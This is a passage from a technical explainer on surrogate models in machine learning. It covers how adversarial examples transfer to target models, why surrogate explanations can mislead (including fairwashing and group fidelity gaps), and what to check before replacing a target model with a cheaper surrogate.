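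Gradient similarity is a better guide to transfer than overall agreement, but it isn't sufficient. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), it often stayed high after further training had begun to reduce transfer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, add a second property, smoothness, meaning that the surrogate's gradient changes little as the input moves. The two can conflict, because adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) makes a surrogate smoother but its gradients less like those of an ordinary target. When this training makes only small changes to the images, the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity and transfer improves, but with large changes the loss outweighs the gain. The data alterations that gave Zhang and colleagues the most accurate surrogates on new images also gave the worst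 transfer.

Giving the surrogate the same architecture as the target helps in many experiments but isn't always necessary. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) attacked language models that classify network traffic. Adversarial examples made on a logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those made on an ensemble of decision trees succeeded 50.1% of the time.

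### When transfer fails

One query to the target is enough to confirm that an adversarial example fools it, however poor the surrogate was. A failure to transfer is only weak evidence that the target is robust, because the surrogate or the attack may be at fault.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) attacked adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with examples from two kinds of surrogate, neither distilled from the targets. The targets averaged 48.1% accuracy against examples from ordinary surrogates, but only 13.2% against those from adversarially trained surrogates. A tester who had used only ordinary surrogates would have greatly overestimated the targets' robustness.

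The attack algorithm also affects how often adversarial examples transfer from the surrogate to the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used one ResNet-50 surrogate to attack a transformer with many algorithms. One algorithm fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but the transformer on only 7.5%. Another fooled the surrogate on 97.5% and the transformer on 46.3%. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that even the surrogate's random starting weights affect which examples transfer.

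In the 2016 experiments by Papernot and colleagues, attacks built on a surrogate both understated and overstated the success rate of direct attacks, which use the target's own gradients. When they adversarially trained a target on changes of up to 0.3 and attacked it with changes of 0.4, examples from the surrogate fooled it 10.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the direct attack. With training changes of 0.15 and attack changes of 0.3, the surrogate's examples succeeded 38.5% of the time and the direct attack only 10.1%. In the second case, the defence had probably made the target's gradients misleading without removing the nearby adversarial examples.

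A proof that the surrogate is robust doesn't apply to the target. In *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) distil a target into a surrogate, then protect the surrogate with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Their guarantee holds for the smoothed surrogate, so a customer who wants the protection has to use that model instead of the target.

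A fidelity test for this use should start with inputs that both models classify correctly and change them within the permitted distance, using several surrogates and attack algorithms. It should measure what share of the examples that fool the surrogate also fool the target, and compare that figure with the rate for random changes of the same size. In *PRADA*, random changes misled a digit classifier 7.5% of the time. Testers should report results for each class, since a good average could hide a class, such as stop signs, that is easy to attack. Contract and Conquer and Model Mimic Attack search around one input, but their failures need the same caution.

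### Explaining the target's decisions

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against surrogate explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation that agrees with the target 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, so nobody can fully trust the explanation, and therefore nobody can fully trust the target. A perfectly faithful explanation would make the target unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead. Rudin recommends using interpretable models from the start and argues that they are often just as accurate on structured data.

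Anyone who can query the target can check whether a particular person falls in the 10% by comparing the two answers. Rudin also raises the harder problem that two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone above a certain salary, while the surrogate approves everyone above a certain credit score. If 95% of applicants are above both thresholds or below both, the models agree 95% of the time. But a refused applicant who follows the surrogate's explanation and improves their credit score will be refused again because their salary is still too low.

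Defenders of surrogates have two main replies. In 2017, before Rudin's paper, Bastani and colleagues argued that replacing a complex model with an interpretable one often reduces accuracy. They wanted a tree to help data scientists find faults in a model, and a physician confirmed that one of their trees had exposed a causal problem in the diabetes model. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), by the philosopher Will Fleisher, compares surrogates to idealised scientific models, which help people understand their subject even though they misrepresent it in some ways.

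These replies work better for a developer than for the refused applicant. A developer can test each hypothesis the surrogate suggests on the target, so an occasional false lead does little harm, but the applicant needs the right reason for one decision. The accuracy argument is also weak for the diabetes model, whose F1 score against real outcomes was only 0.24.

A surrogate's explanation can also change even when the target model stays the same. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes model and compared the tests at corresponding nodes. On average, 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 generated inputs per split, and 67% matched with 20,000. For an older method, the figures were 22% and 25%.

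Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, calculate how many queries it takes to choose the same surrogate reliably. If two candidates have an average difference in loss of D, and the difference varies between inputs with variance V, the number needed is about

n = 2 · Z² · V / D²

where Z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of choosing differently next time. Suppose one tree agrees with the target on 90% of inputs and another on 89%, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of inputs. Choosing between them reliably takes about 5,400 queries. If the second tree agreed on 89.9%, it would take about 540,000. Yet two such similar trees could give a customer completely different reasons.

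### Unequal and misleading explanations

An average fidelity of 90% can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the surrogate disagrees with the target on 300 of them and on 700 of the other 9,000. Its fidelity is 70% for the minority and 92% for everyone else.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues found gaps of this kind in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the American justice system. Training methods designed to protect the worst-served group reduced the gaps in some settings. A small surrogate is likely to have such gaps because fitting the largest group lowers its average loss the most.

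Someone could also choose the disagreements deliberately. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) searched for short lists of rules that agreed closely with an unfair target but looked much fairer. A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a target approves 60% of men and 40% of women, with equal numbers of each. A surrogate that refuses one in six of the approved men and approves one in six of the refused women approves 50% of each group. It appears even-handed and still agrees with the target on 90% of applicants. If women were only 10% of applicants, the surrogate could close the gap by changing answers only for women, and its fidelity would be 98%.

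In a study with domain experts, Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2020) showed that such misleading explanations could be used to manipulate the experts' trust in a black-box model. A high fidelity score therefore does not protect people from being misled by an explanation chosen by someone with an interest in the result.

An auditor should test an explanation on the records of the people who will receive it, and on copies of those records with one feature changed at a time. In the salary example, the altered copies would reveal the mismatch, because changing the credit score would change the surrogate's answer but not the target's. The auditor should measure how often both models respond to a change in the same way, and whether retraining the surrogate gives the same reasons. The auditor should also measure fidelity separately for each population group and for approvals and refusals,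 and compare the gap in approval rates under the two models. For LIME and other local surrogates, the test has to stay within the neighbourhood the explanation claims to cover.

### Replacing the target in service

A company that replaces an expensive target model with a cheaper surrogate will usually check that accuracy hasn't fallen, but this check can miss many changed decisions. Suppose both models predict whether 10,000 loan applicants would repay, and each gets 9,000 right. If they make their errors on different applicants, they could disagree on as many as 2,000.

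| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 8,600 | 400 |
| Target wrong | 400 | 600 |

At 92% fidelity, the surrogate gives 800 of 10,000 people a different decision from the original model. If there are only two possible decisions and both models are equally accurate, half of these changes correct a mistake and half introduce one. The 400 new mistakes could all be refusals of people who would have repaid, and the accuracy figure would not show it.

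Real models differ by similar amounts. At the 93.4% fidelity that Jagielski and colleagues measured with the target's own training set, 66 answers in every 1,000 change. One of Jindal and colleagues' surrogates, the EfficientNet, was 87.6% accurate, 4.6 percentage points below its target's 92.2%. But it agreed with the target on 87.1% of answers, so 12.9% differed, nearly three times the accuracy gap.

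The same figures imply that this surrogate copied less than half of the target's mistakes, assuming that its best accuracy and best fidelity come from the same trained version. The target was wrong on 7.8% of images. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.5 points below its accuracy, so it corrected slightly more of those mistakes than it copied. It can therefore have copied the target's mistakes on at most 3.7% of images.

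Training the surrogate averages out the target's random errors but not systematic ones like the missing flood risk. Even where distillation reduces the total number of mistakes, as in the jet-tagging study, a user who had learned to work around the target's mistakes would still encounter some new ones.

Confidence also matters if the service acts on it. Suppose a company sends every answer with less than 90% confidence to a human reviewer. In the BMW example with mismatched temperatures, both models answer "car", but the photograph would go to a reviewer only if the company used the surrogate, which gives 67% confidence where the target gives 98%.

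Matching the target's confidence isn't always desirable. If a target is 95% confident in a set of yes-or-no answers and right about 85% of them, a perfect copy is just as overconfident. A surrogate that gave 85% would be better calibrated but less faithful, with a KL divergence of about 0.05 instead of zero. In Stanton and colleagues' ensemble experiments, more faithful surrogates were also better calibrated, probably because the ensembles were well calibrated. Surrogates tend to exaggerate their targets' low confidence, so the company should check confidence separately, even when top-1 agreement is high.

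Before switching, the company can run both models on the same recent customer requests and act only on the target's answers. It should mainly measure how many decisions change and, where the true outcome is known, how many of those changes are corrections and how many are new mistakes. It should also compare calibration and count how many cases cross each confidence threshold it uses. It should calculate these figures separately for each customer group and for people close to a decision threshold, with enough cases in each. If the models agree on 90% of cases in a group of 500 people, the margin of error for that agreement rate is about 2.6 percentage points.
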